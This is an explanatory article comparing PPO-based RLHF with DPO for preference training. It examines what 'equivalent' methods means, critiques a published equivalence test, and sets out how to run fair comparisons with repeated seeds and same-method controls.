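# Testing whether two alignment training methods produce functionally identical models

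## What it means for two training methods to give the same model

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take a model that already writes fluent answers and adjust it using many comparisons, in each of which a person or another model has read two responses to a prompt and marked one as better. There are several methods for doing this, and research papers often describe two of them as equivalent. A team that wants to switch methods, usually because the other one is cheaper or simpler to run, needs to know whether the switch will change the model it ships. Knowing that a paper calls the methods "equivalent" isn't enough, because authors use the word to mean at least five different things.

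### Two routes from comparisons to a model

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt with two responses, one of which somebody preferred. Most methods read these pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

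P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance and a lead of 3 a 95% chance.

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which gives each response a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, and training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), averaged over the preference pairs. The second stage trains the policy, the language model that writes the responses. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

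average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

This pipeline keeps several models in play and has to generate text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution. For any reward r, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response y to a prompt x by a factor that grows with its reward:

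π(y|x) = ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

and the awkward last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it disappears on subtraction. What remains is the implicit reward: β times the log of a response's probability relative to the reference model. With implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores, the reward-model loss becomes the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

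−log σ( β log(π(preferred|x) / ref(preferred|x)) − β log(π(other|x) / ref(other|x)) )

Developers minimise this directly on the preference pairs, as in ordinary supervised training.

### One margin from four log-probabilities

The expression inside σ is the margin: the score of one response minus the score of the other. Computing it for a policy takes four numbers. Here is an invented pair, with β = 0.1:

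| Log-probability under | Preferred response | Other response |
|---|---|---|
| the trained policy | −48 | −55 |
| the reference model | −50 | −52 |

The preferred response has gained 2 relative to the reference, so its implicit reward is 0.2. The other has lost 3, so its implicit reward is −0.3. The margin is 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance that the preferred response wins, and the DPO loss on this pair is 0.47.

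A comparison of models should use margins because raw scores carry an arbitrary offset. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding to a reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Two reward models can therefore give different scores to every response and still have the same margins.

The implicit-reward margin is also relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference gave the preferred response a log-probability of −55 and the other −50, and training moved them to −53 and −51. With β = 0.1, the margin is positive, at 0.3, yet the policy still gives the worse response about seven times the probability of the better one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base their criticism of DPO on cases like this in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*.

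### Five senses of "the same"

*Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on RLHF calls DPO "one of the interchangeable optimizers" of modern post-training, but also describes it as a path to a solid model, not the best one. "Interchangeable" here can only mean that DPO can be used at the same stage of the pipeline as the other optimizers, which is weaker than any of the senses below.

| Sense | What the two sides have in common |
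|---|---|
| Same objective | the function that training minimises, up to a constant or a positive factor |
| Same optimum | the policy that perfect optimisation would reach |
| Same decisions | the sign of the margin on each preference pair in a particular set |
| Same outputs | the probability of every response to every prompt |
| Same results | performance on the tasks and judgements that matter in use |

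Some training methods have exactly the same objective, though this is uncommon. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves it for supervised fine-tuning and a variant of SPIN, a method that compares human-written demonstrations with the model's own samples. The extra term in the variant's gradient averages to zero, so both methods make the same update in expectation. Methods with the same objective have the same optimum if they search the same class of models on the same data. They can still produce different models, because training stops short of the optimum and a large network can have many parameter settings that are almost equally good. Even two runs of one method differ when their random seeds do.

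PPO-based RLHF and DPO do not have the same objective in this sense. RLHF averages over responses that the policy writes during training, while DPO averages over a fixed list of pairs. The derivation above shows only that they share an optimum under certain conditions. Swamy and colleagues prove this assuming that reward models and policies can express the same set of scoring functions and that the policy network can express the ideal policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyze what happens otherwise, still with unlimited data. If the policy network is too limited to express the ideal policy but the reward model is adequate, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If only the reward model is too limited, the order reverses. If both are too limited, the methods perform equally well when the policy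 and reward model can express the same rewards, but either method may do better when one model is more expressive than the other.

Yang and colleagues also require the RLHF-optimal policy to give the preferred response the higher probability in every pair. When it does not, they argue, the two methods have different goals. That conclusion seems too strong, because with unlimited data the DPO loss is smallest when the margin equals the true difference in reward, whatever the reference model, and the RLHF optimum has exactly that margin. The two methods therefore share an optimum even when the reference model is bad, though a bad reference can make that optimum a policy that still favours the worse response.

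Two methods that share an optimum can still produce different models in practice. Swamy and colleagues tested this on a summarisation task. They started the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint, trained both on the same preference data, kept the optimiser and hyperparameters fixed, and ran three seeds. According to their theorems, the methods should have tied, but the policies trained through a reward model had clearly higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4o. One possible explanation is limited data. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, the error of a well-chosen reward-model estimator shrinks like k log d / n, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than d / n. The original DPO paper also reports that DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text, although the two methods share an optimum.

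In the strict sense, two models are functionally identical if they assign the same probability to every response for every prompt, even if their weights differ. They then also make the same decisions, as long as both margins use the same reference model, and produce the same results, apart from sampling noise, when run with the same settings. Their training objectives may still differ, because two unrelated methods could in principle arrive at the same policy.

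Two policies that make the same decisions need not produce the same outputs. If their margins were equal on every pair of possible responses, they would be the same policy, because their probabilities could differ only by a constant factor per prompt, and that factor must be one since both sets of probabilities sum to one. But a real test covers only a finite set of pairs, and a decision keeps only the sign of each margin.

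For the invented pair from before, a second policy with log-probabilities of −53 and −60 has the same margin of 0.5 as the first, although it is about 150 times less likely to write either response. The missing probability has gone to other texts, and the pair contains no information about them. This is a familiar effect of DPO. Lambert shows a training run of a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the log-probability of the preferred responses could still fall.

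In an extreme case from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on preference pairs about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. The model's implicit reward ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of unseen pairs, but the model wrote no correct routes when asked to produce them. A policy that could solve the task might make almost identical decisions on those pairs. Two models that make the same decisions therefore may not produce the same outputs either.

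Agreement may not carry over to other pairs. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained separate reward models and implicit ones from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. The responses expressed agreement or disagreement with a statement. On the original wordings, both kinds chose correctly every time, so their decision match was 100%. On paraphrases with the same meaning, the separate reward models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, so the decision match fell to about 2%. This difference also matters for PPO, which produces both a reward model and a policy with its own implicit reward. A report of "the margins of the PPO model" has to state which of the two it used.

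Getting the same results is the sense of "the same model" closest to what a team cares about, but it implies none of the other senses. A win rate is an average, so two models can reach the same figure by winning on different prompts. They can also write different answers that a judge finds equally good. Results also cover only the tasks tested, so two models that tie on summarisation may still answer a medical question differently.

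### Two trained models or two methods

Objectives and optima are properties of the training methods, so they can be compared mathematically without training anything. Comparing decisions, outputs and results requires trained models, and shows only whether a particular PPO model and a particular DPO model behave alike on the prompts tested. The claim that PPO and DPO produce models that behave alike is much broader, because it also covers runs that nobody has done yet, with other seeds and perhaps other data, base models and settings.

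Comparing one pair of models samples each method only once, and the result can depend heavily on the setting, so it may not hold in general. Using GPT-2 Large, Shi and colleagues compared RLHF with an online form of DPO, which collects new preference pairs from the current policy. RLHF performed better with an ideal reward model and half of the policy's layers frozen, but online DPO performed better with a fully trainable policy and a deliberately weakened reward model.

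The team at the start of this section needs something in between. It has to know whether, with its own base model and data, changing the method alters the result by more than some tolerance, the largest difference it will still count as "the same". For that it also has to know how much two runs of its present method differ. The claim is still about methods, because the team will train again next month, but it is narrow enough to test because it doesn't cover every model anyone might train.

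### What the usual measures compare

Gaikwad (2025), in *OPAL*, starts from an algebraic argument that PPO with a reward model and DPO reduce to the same form, and tests on trained models whether they are also "functionally indistinguishable". The test combines four measures, each of which looks at a different object:

- Kendall's tau compares scores: it takes the two models' margins on the same preference pairs and asks how far both lists put them in the same order.
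- Decision match compares choices, as the share of preference pairs on which the two margins have the same sign.
- The difference in win rate compares average wins, where a judge decides how often each model's response beats a comparison response.
- McNemar's test compares wins prompt by prompt: it takes the discordant prompts, on which one model wins and the other loses, and asks whether they split evenly between the two.

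Tau and decision match provide evidence about whether two models make the same decisions, and tau also reflects the relative size of the margins. The win-rate difference and McNemar's test provide evidence about whether the models get the same results. None of the four compares the probabilities of the responses that the models would write on their own, so a claim that the models produce the same outputs needs other evidence.

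## A published four-part test and its result

Gaikwad describes the test in an appendix to the first version of *OPAL*, from September 2025. The two models passed, with almost identical margins and win rates that differed by 0.3 points. This result is much weaker evidence that PPO and DPO are interchangeable than it looks, partly because the appendix leaves out basic details of the experiment, and partly because the theory behind the test has a gap, which Gaikwad largely concedes in the second version.

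### One formula for many objectives

Gaikwad treats a training objective as a recipe for computing margins. The recipe starts with a base score for each response and takes the difference between the two responses in a preference pair. It then adjusts that difference in a series of steps. A step can subtract a penalty, such as a charge for length, or multiply by a weight, which makes some pairs count for more than others. Under certain conditions the whole series collapses into one formula, the normal form:

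M = (Δf − Δref) × w

Δf is the difference between the two scores after all the penalties, Δref is an offset that comes from the reference model, and w is the product of all the weights.

The collapse works if and only if the offset is fixed, the penalties are additive, and no weight depends on a margin from an earlier step. In one of Gaikwad's small counterexamples, the offset changes between two prompts. The scores of the two responses differ by 0.20 on each prompt, but the offset is +0.50 on the first and −0.50 on the second. Subtracting the offset gives margins of −0.30 and +0.70. The same score difference therefore leads to opposite decisions, and no fixed offset can reproduce both.

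To compare methods, Gaikwad writes each one's normal form into a standard file and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical files. PPO with a reward model has the same normal form as DPO, because the KL term counts as another additive penalty and the weight is one. Methods with the same normal form have equivalent gradients (the gradient is the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters). Gaikwad therefore predicts that two runs of such methods with the same starting point, data and settings should produce models whose behaviour is indistinguishable.

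The files simplify both methods. For DPO, they use a single offset for the whole dataset. In real DPO, the offset is the difference between the reference model's two log-probabilities, so it changes from pair to pair. It was 2 in the previous section's invented pair and −5 in the example with the bad reference. This is easy to fix by moving the reference log-probabilities into the score, as Gaikwad does in the second version.

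The PPO entry is harder to defend. KL divergence is an average over everything the policy might write for a prompt, so it has one value per prompt and cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. Read literally, the formula then leaves only the reward model's margin, which matches the margin of a DPO policy once both have been trained to the optimum. The matching hash therefore reflects the known result that the two methods can share an optimum and gives no information about how either method reaches it.

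### The design and the figures

The protocol is to train "a modest model" with each method on the same preference pairs, using the same initialisation, optimiser and seed. Gaikwad also asks for the same data split, tokenizer, training schedule and decoding settings. The test then compares margins on preference pairs held back from training, and wins on the models' own responses, as judged by a reward model.

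| Measure | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau between the margins | at least 0.99 | 0.992 |
| Decision match | at least 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Difference in win rate | 95% interval overlaps zero | +0.3 points, interval −0.6 to +1.2 |
| McNemar's test | no requirement | p = 0.71 |

A tau of 0.992 means if you pick two preference pairs at random, the models agree 99.6% of the time on which has the larger margin. The decision match means the models preferred different responses on 3 of every 1,000 pairs. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which recomputes the difference on 1,000 random resamples of the data to measure how much it varies. McNemar's p-value of 0.71 means that if each model were equally likely to win a discordant prompt, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 71% of the time.

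McNemar's test is one of the four measures, but the acceptance rule doesn't use it, so the models could have passed even if the test had given a p-value of 0.001. The same appendix contains a second experiment, in which a shifted reference is supposed to make two models differ predictably.

### What the appendix leaves out

Gaikwad does not name the model or report its size, the number of preference pairs, or the number of prompts. Nothing in the paper indicates that the run was repeated.

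The number of prompts matters because a small test gives a wide interval, which can easily include zero. Readers can't work out that number from the interval alone. If the bootstrap kept both models' results on each prompt together, an interval of ±0.9 points could come from about 470 prompts if the models' results differed on 1% of them, or from about 4,700 if they differed on 10%.

Without repeat runs, there is no same-method control. If two DPO runs with different seeds agreed with a tau of 0.999, the 0.992 between the PPO and DPO models would suggest that the method matters. If the two DPO runs agreed less well than that, 0.992 would be surprisingly high. The result is already surprising given that Swamy and colleagues, in a similarly matched comparison, found that policies trained through a reward model did better.

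It is also unclear whether the first two figures use the margins of PPO's reward model or those of its policy. If Gaikwad used the reward model's margins, tau and decision match compare two scoring functions that learned from the same pairs with the same kind of loss, and neither figure measures the PPO policy. Also, if the judge is the reward model that PPO trained against, its scores are biased towards the PPO model.

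The published material suggests that the experiment was a minor addition. The abstract lists worked examples, conversions between methods and small stress tests, but does not mention a trained model. Elsewhere in the paper, Gaikwad calls the demonstrations "toy" and says they need no large-scale training. This description does not rule out a small training run, but it does not mention one.

The public code, as the paper describes it, would not reproduce the four figures in the table above. The reproducibility statement says that the code reproduces all demonstrations and tables, but it lists only a library that computes normal forms and hashes, converters for DPO and for RRHF (a method that learns from rankings), the small counterexamples, some sample files and a set of automatic tests. Nothing on the list trains a model or computes a win rate, so a reader who followed the instructions would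 get hashes and warnings about broken assumptions instead.

The run may still have taken place, and there may be a training script that is not on the list. But nobody can repeat the experiment from the description, so its figures are better used as an example of a passing result than as evidence about PPO and DPO.

### Why the gradients differ

Even with a well-documented pass, the theory would have a problem. Equal normal forms do not imply equal gradients for PPO, because PPO learns from responses it generates itself.

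Write ∇ log π(y|x) for the change in parameters that most quickly raises the probability of response y. Yang and colleagues give the gradient of the DPO loss, and a DPO step moves against it, in the direction

β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(preferred|x) − ∇ log π(other|x)], averaged over the fixed preference pairs

Differentiating the RLHF objective gives a different expression:

[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x))] × ∇ log π(y|x), averaged over responses y that the current policy writes

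DPO weights each pair by σ(−margin), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to about 0.05 at a margin of 3. This weight doesn't directly depend on how likely the policy is to write either response. In RLHF, a response that the policy almost never writes has almost no influence, however good it is.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ on the first step. A policy has three possible responses to a prompt and writes A 1% of the time, B 1% and C 98%. The only preference pair ranks A above B. Suppose each response has its own adjustable parameter, which raises or lowers its probability relative to the others, and β is 0.1. The entries below are the average gradients before training, when the policy still equals the reference model.

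| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.0500 | −0.0500 | 0 |
| RLHF, rewards 1, 0 and 0 | +0.0099 | −0.0001 | −0.0098 |
| RLHF, rewards 1, 0 and 2 | −0.0097 | −0.0197 | +0.0294 |

DPO raises A, lowers B and leaves the parameter for C unchanged. RLHF's result depends heavily on C, which makes up nearly everything the policy writes. C never appeared in a comparison, so the data don't determine the reward model's score for it. If that score is 0, RLHF raises A at the expense of C, but if it is 2, RLHF lowers A, the response that people preferred. The reward models in these two cases have the same margin between A and B, the only pair in the data.

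PPO adds features to this basic gradient, such as a limit on how far one update can move the policy, but it still learns from the policy's own responses. Sharing a seed doesn't help either, because DPO uses the random numbers it fixes to shuffle its pairs, while PPO also uses them to choose the words of its responses.

Despite their different gradients, both methods could still produce the same policy if the pairs covered all three responses, data were unlimited and the policy could assign any probabilities. Real language models can't assign arbitrary probabilities, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what can happen under this limitation, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

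Their example also has three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. θ starts at zero, so all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 1. The second response is the best, so θ should fall, and RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower it.

DPO's effect depends on which pairs are in the data. If most pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO raises θ, because only a higher θ makes the first beat the third. Raising θ also makes the best response less likely. At θ = 0.5, for instance, the average reward has dropped to 0.88. If most pairs compare the first response with the second, DPO lowers θ, as it should. Both datasets have the same true rewards and the same margin formula.

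The proof uses a large β, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, and the example is deliberately extreme. The proof still shows that two methods can share a formula and produce different models.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes DPO as appealing for training on another model's responses, because DPO can use responses from any source. But the paper also points out that DPO has no theoretical guarantee of how much a fall in its loss raises the expected reward.

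That gap can appear within a single training run. In an experiment in *Ultra-DPO* (2026), a DPO policy kept improving at picking the preferred response in unseen pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. But its win rate against the reference policy rose at first, then declined, which its decisions on preference pairs alone would not have shown.

The two gradients can be made to match, but only by changing how DPO gets its data. Shi and colleagues derive the required sampling rule. Pairs must come from the current policy, and each is weighted by one divided by the slope of σ at its margin, which favors pairs with wide margins. A pair with a margin of 3 is then sampled about five and a half times as often as a pair with a margin of zero that is equally probable under the policy. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed list of pairs, so it cannot follow this rule as the policy changes.

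### The second version

Gaikwad rewrote the paper in 2026 under the title *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* The new version presents an algorithm that takes a preference objective and returns either its normal form or a counterexample showing that it has none. Of the 33 methods examined, 25 have a normal form, and there are 14 distinct forms among them. Ten methods, including DPO, share the most common form.

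Gaikwad no longer includes PPO-based RLHF in that group and now places it outside the framework, because it updates the policy on whole generated responses and never works with explicit pairs. The revised theory therefore makes no prediction about PPO and DPO, the one pair of methods that Gaikwad claimed to have tested in the first version. The revision also omits that experiment.

The second version also changes the treatment of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), another reinforcement learning algorithm. The first version gave GRPO a normal form, different from DPO's, as long as its weights did not depend on the scores. In the second, Gaikwad proves that GRPO has no normal form, because it scores each response relative to the others in its group. For example, if a group contains only two responses, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, their relative scores differ by 2.0. If two weaker responses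 are added, the difference falls to about 0.9, although the original two responses and their rewards are unchanged.

For methods that do share a normal form, Gaikwad now claims only that they have the same best policy and, at that optimum, the same sign on every margin. Gaikwad accepts that their gradients can differ in size, that they can converge to different parameters, and that the equivalence applies to unlimited data. This withdraws the reasoning behind the original test, which was that equivalent gradients would produce indistinguishable models.

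The paper still advises practitioners to choose between equivalent methods based on numerical stability rather than expected final performance. An appendix supports this advice with a proof sketch that equivalent objectives always push the parameters in the same direction. The sketch wrongly assumes that the direction depends only on the signs of the margins, when it also depends on their size.

Suppose one pair has a margin of 0 and pushes a parameter up with strength 1, while another has a margin of 3 and pushes it down with strength 2. DPO's logistic loss gives the pairs weights of about 0.5 and 0.05, so the parameter goes up. A loss that rewards every increase in margin equally gives both pairs the same weight, so the parameter goes down. Both losses use the same margins and would count as equivalent under the scheme. A team that wants to replace one such method with another still has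 to train both and compare the models.

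## Setting up a fair comparison

A fair comparison depends largely on decisions made before the first training run. A team that has already seen its results can usually find a reason to drop a bad run, or to prefer a measure on which the methods tie. A team should therefore first write down the claim it is testing and the largest difference it will still count as identical. Next it fixes the training and test conditions, decides how to set each method's hyperparameters, and holds out the test material. After that, it trains several models with each method, and compares runs of the same method before comparing the methods.

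### The claim and the conditions

A testable claim might read: "With our 8-billion-parameter base model and our current preference pairs, replacing PPO with DPO changes the average win rate by less than 2 points." The average is over both training runs and prompts. The 2-point tolerance should reflect how much difference the team can accept in use. The plan should also state the number of runs, whether PPO's margins come from its reward model or its policy, and how failed runs will be handled. If the team would restart a failed run in production, it can do the same in the test, as long as the same rule applies to both methods.

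Writing down a prediction before an experiment makes it hard to explain away a result that contradicts it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They predicted that training examples selected for their structure would beat randomly drawn ones by more than 2 points. The difference was 0.5 points, and they dropped the claim.

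*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) gives a useful example of how to control the conditions. Li built OxRL, a framework that runs 51 training methods on shared code. For methods that learn from fixed data, runs use the same base model, data order, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of epochs, and differ only in the loss function.

PPO and DPO setups can't match this closely, because PPO also needs a reward model and generates text as it trains. "The same amount of training" is also ambiguous. SGRPO, one of OxRL's online reinforcement learning methods, took about 2.8 GPU-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while DPO took 0.33. For a claim about switching methods, matching the preference pairs and base model makes most sense, with the compute used reported separately.

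Test conditions matter as much as training conditions, so both models need the same prompt template, length limit, sampling settings and rule for reading their answers. Li's main test is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with 1,319 test questions. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model gets 10.7% on it when only the requested answer format counts, and 62.9% when other formats are accepted. At 7 billion parameters, the best and worst methods under the strict rule are 9.4 points apart, but the same two methods are only 0.7 points apart under the lenient one. A team that chooses the rule after seeing the results can therefore choose whether the methods appear to differ.

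### Shared or separately tuned hyperparameters

Using the same hyperparameters for every method takes little compute and prevents researchers from favouring one method by tuning it for longer. Li ran 20 variants of DPO without tuning any of them, arguing that most practitioners use published defaults and that a separate search for each variant would multiply the number of runs.

The same hyperparameter value can mean different things in different methods. One of Li's variants, SimPO, drops the reference model and uses a response's average log-probability per token. Its loss also subtracts a target, which Li set to 0.5, from the margin. Li used β = 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, but DPO multiplies β by a total over the whole response and SimPO multiplies it by an average. SimPO therefore reaches the target only when the preferred response's average log-probability per token is at least 5 higher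 than the other's, which makes its typical token about 150 times as probable. Few pairs of fluent responses will differ that much, so SimPO keeps training on all of them with almost equal weight. Its results at these settings may be a poor guide to its results at others.

The case for separate tuning also applies to decoding. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that changing the sampling temperature alone could move a model's accuracy on small maths tests by up to 15 points. They recommend comparing models with each at its best setting.

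Tuning also introduces bias, because the best of many noisy runs looks better than it is. If ten settings are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score will on average be about 3 points too high. Both methods should therefore get the same number of trials, and the team should retrain the winning settings with new seeds. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) does something similar: it compares SimPO with a new method on three fresh seeds and lists the seed from the development phase separately.

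Shared settings can hide a real difference between the methods as easily as they can create a false one, since a bad setting may reduce the better method's performance to that of the other. Whether to share settings or tune each method separately should depend on what the team will do after the switch. The team should test with its current configuration if it plans to change only the method, but tune both methods if it would tune the new one before release.

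### Held-out pairs and prompts

The team needs separate sets of preference pairs for training, tuning and the final test, plus separate prompts for the win rates. It should split the pairs by prompt. Otherwise, pairs that share a prompt can end up in both the training and test sets, and the test will partly measure memorization. Some test pairs should also come from another source or use new wordings, because Razin and colleagues saw perfect agreement fall sharply on paraphrases.

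Evaluators should record each run's result on every item, since an average can't show where two models differ. In *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, two SimPO runs with different seeds both scored 57.2% overall, but they scored 57.0% and 55.0% on the 200 questions about four events. Two runs of KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, differed by 6.5 points on those 200 questions but tied on the questions about six events.

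### Why one shared seed is not enough

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In preference training, it usually sets the order of the data and the starting values of any new parameters. Using seed 42 for both methods makes the experiment easier to repeat, but it gives only one run of each method, and another seed might reverse the result. There is also no safe seed to standardise on. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on a range of language tasks, and none was consistently better.

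Resampling the prompts doesn't solve this. A bootstrap over prompts asks how the difference between two particular models might change with other prompts. Those two models stay fixed throughout, so the interval can be very narrow and still tell the team nothing about next month's run. For R runs of each method and n prompts, the uncertainty in the average difference is roughly

variance = (σ_A² + σ_B²) / R + (prompt variance) / n

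where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations between runs of each method. More prompts shrink the second term, but only more runs shrink the first.

OxRL shows the size of the problem. These are Li's GSM8K scores for three runs each of DPO and KTO at 1.5 billion parameters, in per cent:

| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Mean | Deviation in the paper | Sample deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
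| DPO | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| KTO | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 51.15 | 1.77 | 2.17 |

The difference between one DPO run and one KTO run has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The paper's deviations give a lower figure, √(0.61² + 1.77²), or about 1.9 points, because Li divides the squared deviations by the number of runs. That is correct only if these three runs are the whole population. Estimating how future runs will vary requires dividing by the number of runs minus one. Depending on which single runs a researcher had, KTO could look 0.7 points worse than DPO or 5.0 points better.

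A test on prompts can mislead. The two KTO runs with the largest gap in scores solved 702 and 645 of the 1,319 problems. Even if they disagreed on as many as 401 problems, the split would be 229 to 172, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.005. That would be a real difference between the two models, but the training method could not explain it because both were trained with KTO.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains why this happens. When a model samples its answers, the random errors on different questions are independent and largely cancel out, but a training seed can shift the results on many questions together. Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. More pairs differed significantly than chance would predict on a set of factual questions, and fewer did on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. Wang also warns against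 relying on seeds alone, because repeated runs on the same questions can't show how the result depends on the choice of questions.

Averaging over more runs reduces the standard error slowly. In the OxRL example, it is 1.3 points with three runs of each method, and reducing it to 0.5 takes about 21 runs of each. For DPO, 21 runs would take about 7 GPU-hours at 1.5 billion parameters and about 126 at 7 billion. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose runs varied more, calculated that they would need about 11 runs per condition to detect a 6.3-point difference reliably and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point difference, both more than they had the resources to do.

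A few runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With three runs, the 95% interval for the true value extends from about half the estimate to six times it. With two, the interval is so wide that it is almost useless. Li suggests that DPO training becomes less stable at 3 billion parameters, but the data can't support a comparison with the smaller model. The reported deviation of 2.01 points comes from only two runs, at 16.45% and 12.43%, and again uses the population formula. The sample formula gives 2.84 points, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 91.

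Using the same seeds for both methods requires no extra runs and may make the measured difference between them less variable. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning methods on a 7-billion-parameter model with three shared seeds. The gains were 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with about 0.6 expected from independent seeds. Sharing seeds did not help in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), where the gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points varied slightly more than independent seeds would predict. That paper's significance test treats each pair of runs as one observation, which is the right unit for a claim about methods. PPO and DPO use their random numbers for different things, so there is little reason to expect sharing seeds to help much when comparing them.

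Teams that can't do many training runs can partly substitute checkpoints from a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters from scratch, varying the starting values in half of them and the data order in the other half. The benchmarks on which scores varied widely between these models were mostly those on which scores also varied widely between the last checkpoints of a single run. Checkpoints can therefore help a team avoid noisy benchmarks, but the study covers pretraining, and a correlation across benchmarks doesn't show how much scores vary between runs of a particular preference method.

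### The same-method control

The team gets its same-method control by running the current method several times. Three PPO runs and three DPO runs give three PPO–PPO pairs, three DPO–DPO pairs and nine mixed pairs. The team computes every measure on all fifteen pairs, and the same-method pairs provide the baseline that Gaikwad's tau of 0.992 lacked.

The fifteen pairs come from only six models, so they are not independent observations. One way to account for this is to shuffle the method labels. There are ten ways to split six runs into two groups of three, so the true split would separate the runs best one time in ten by chance alone. With four runs of each method the figure is one in 35, and with five it is one in 126. With three runs of each, a team can therefore estimate roughly how noisy its training is, but it can't establish a small effect of the method with this test.

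Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran this control only after spending weeks improving their training data. They retrained one configuration with new seeds and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was wider than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They advise running the control first.

Their runs also show that each measure needs its own control. Across the three seeds, the share of answers that missed the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%, while the typical length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Two runs nearly tied and one fell far below them, so a standard deviation describes the results poorly. If one run in three fails like this, an average over a few runs depends mainly on how many failures it includes, so the team should list every run.

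Each repeat has to rerun the whole method. For PPO, that includes retraining the reward model, because reward models also vary. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, on top of the same frozen language model, and they gave clearly different scores to the same responses. Some of that spread may come from the arbitrary offset in raw scores, which is another reason to compare margins. But reward models can also disagree about which response is best. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), two reward models built on language models from different pretraining runs picked different winners out of 16 responses more than half the time, while models that shared a pretraining run agreed more. Reusing one base model in the control is therefore fine if the team will keep that model, but it understates the variation to expect if the team will soon replace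 it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reran every stage of training for each of three seeds, starting each stage from the checkpoint that the same seed had produced.

### When different seeds give identical runs

All this assumes that changing the seed changes the run, which it didn't at first in OxRL. Li trained models with seeds 42, 123 and 456, and the 1.5-billion-parameter DPO models all scored exactly 51.18%.

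The three supposedly different runs made byte-for-byte identical updates because of a default setting. OxRL uses PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and shuffles the training examples with a PyTorch component called DistributedSampler, which has its own seed. That seed is 0 unless the programmer passes in another. OxRL never passed one, so every run trained on the examples in the same order. The runs also started from the same pretrained weights and used deterministic arithmetic, so there was no other source of randomness.

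Li found the fault after the experiments, fixed it, and retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but the old DPO score was higher than all three new ones, and SimPO fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. The fault had hidden the noise and also made one lucky run look like three that agreed. After the fix, KTO's lead over DPO grew from 0.5 points with no apparent uncertainty to 2.1 points with a great deal of uncertainty.

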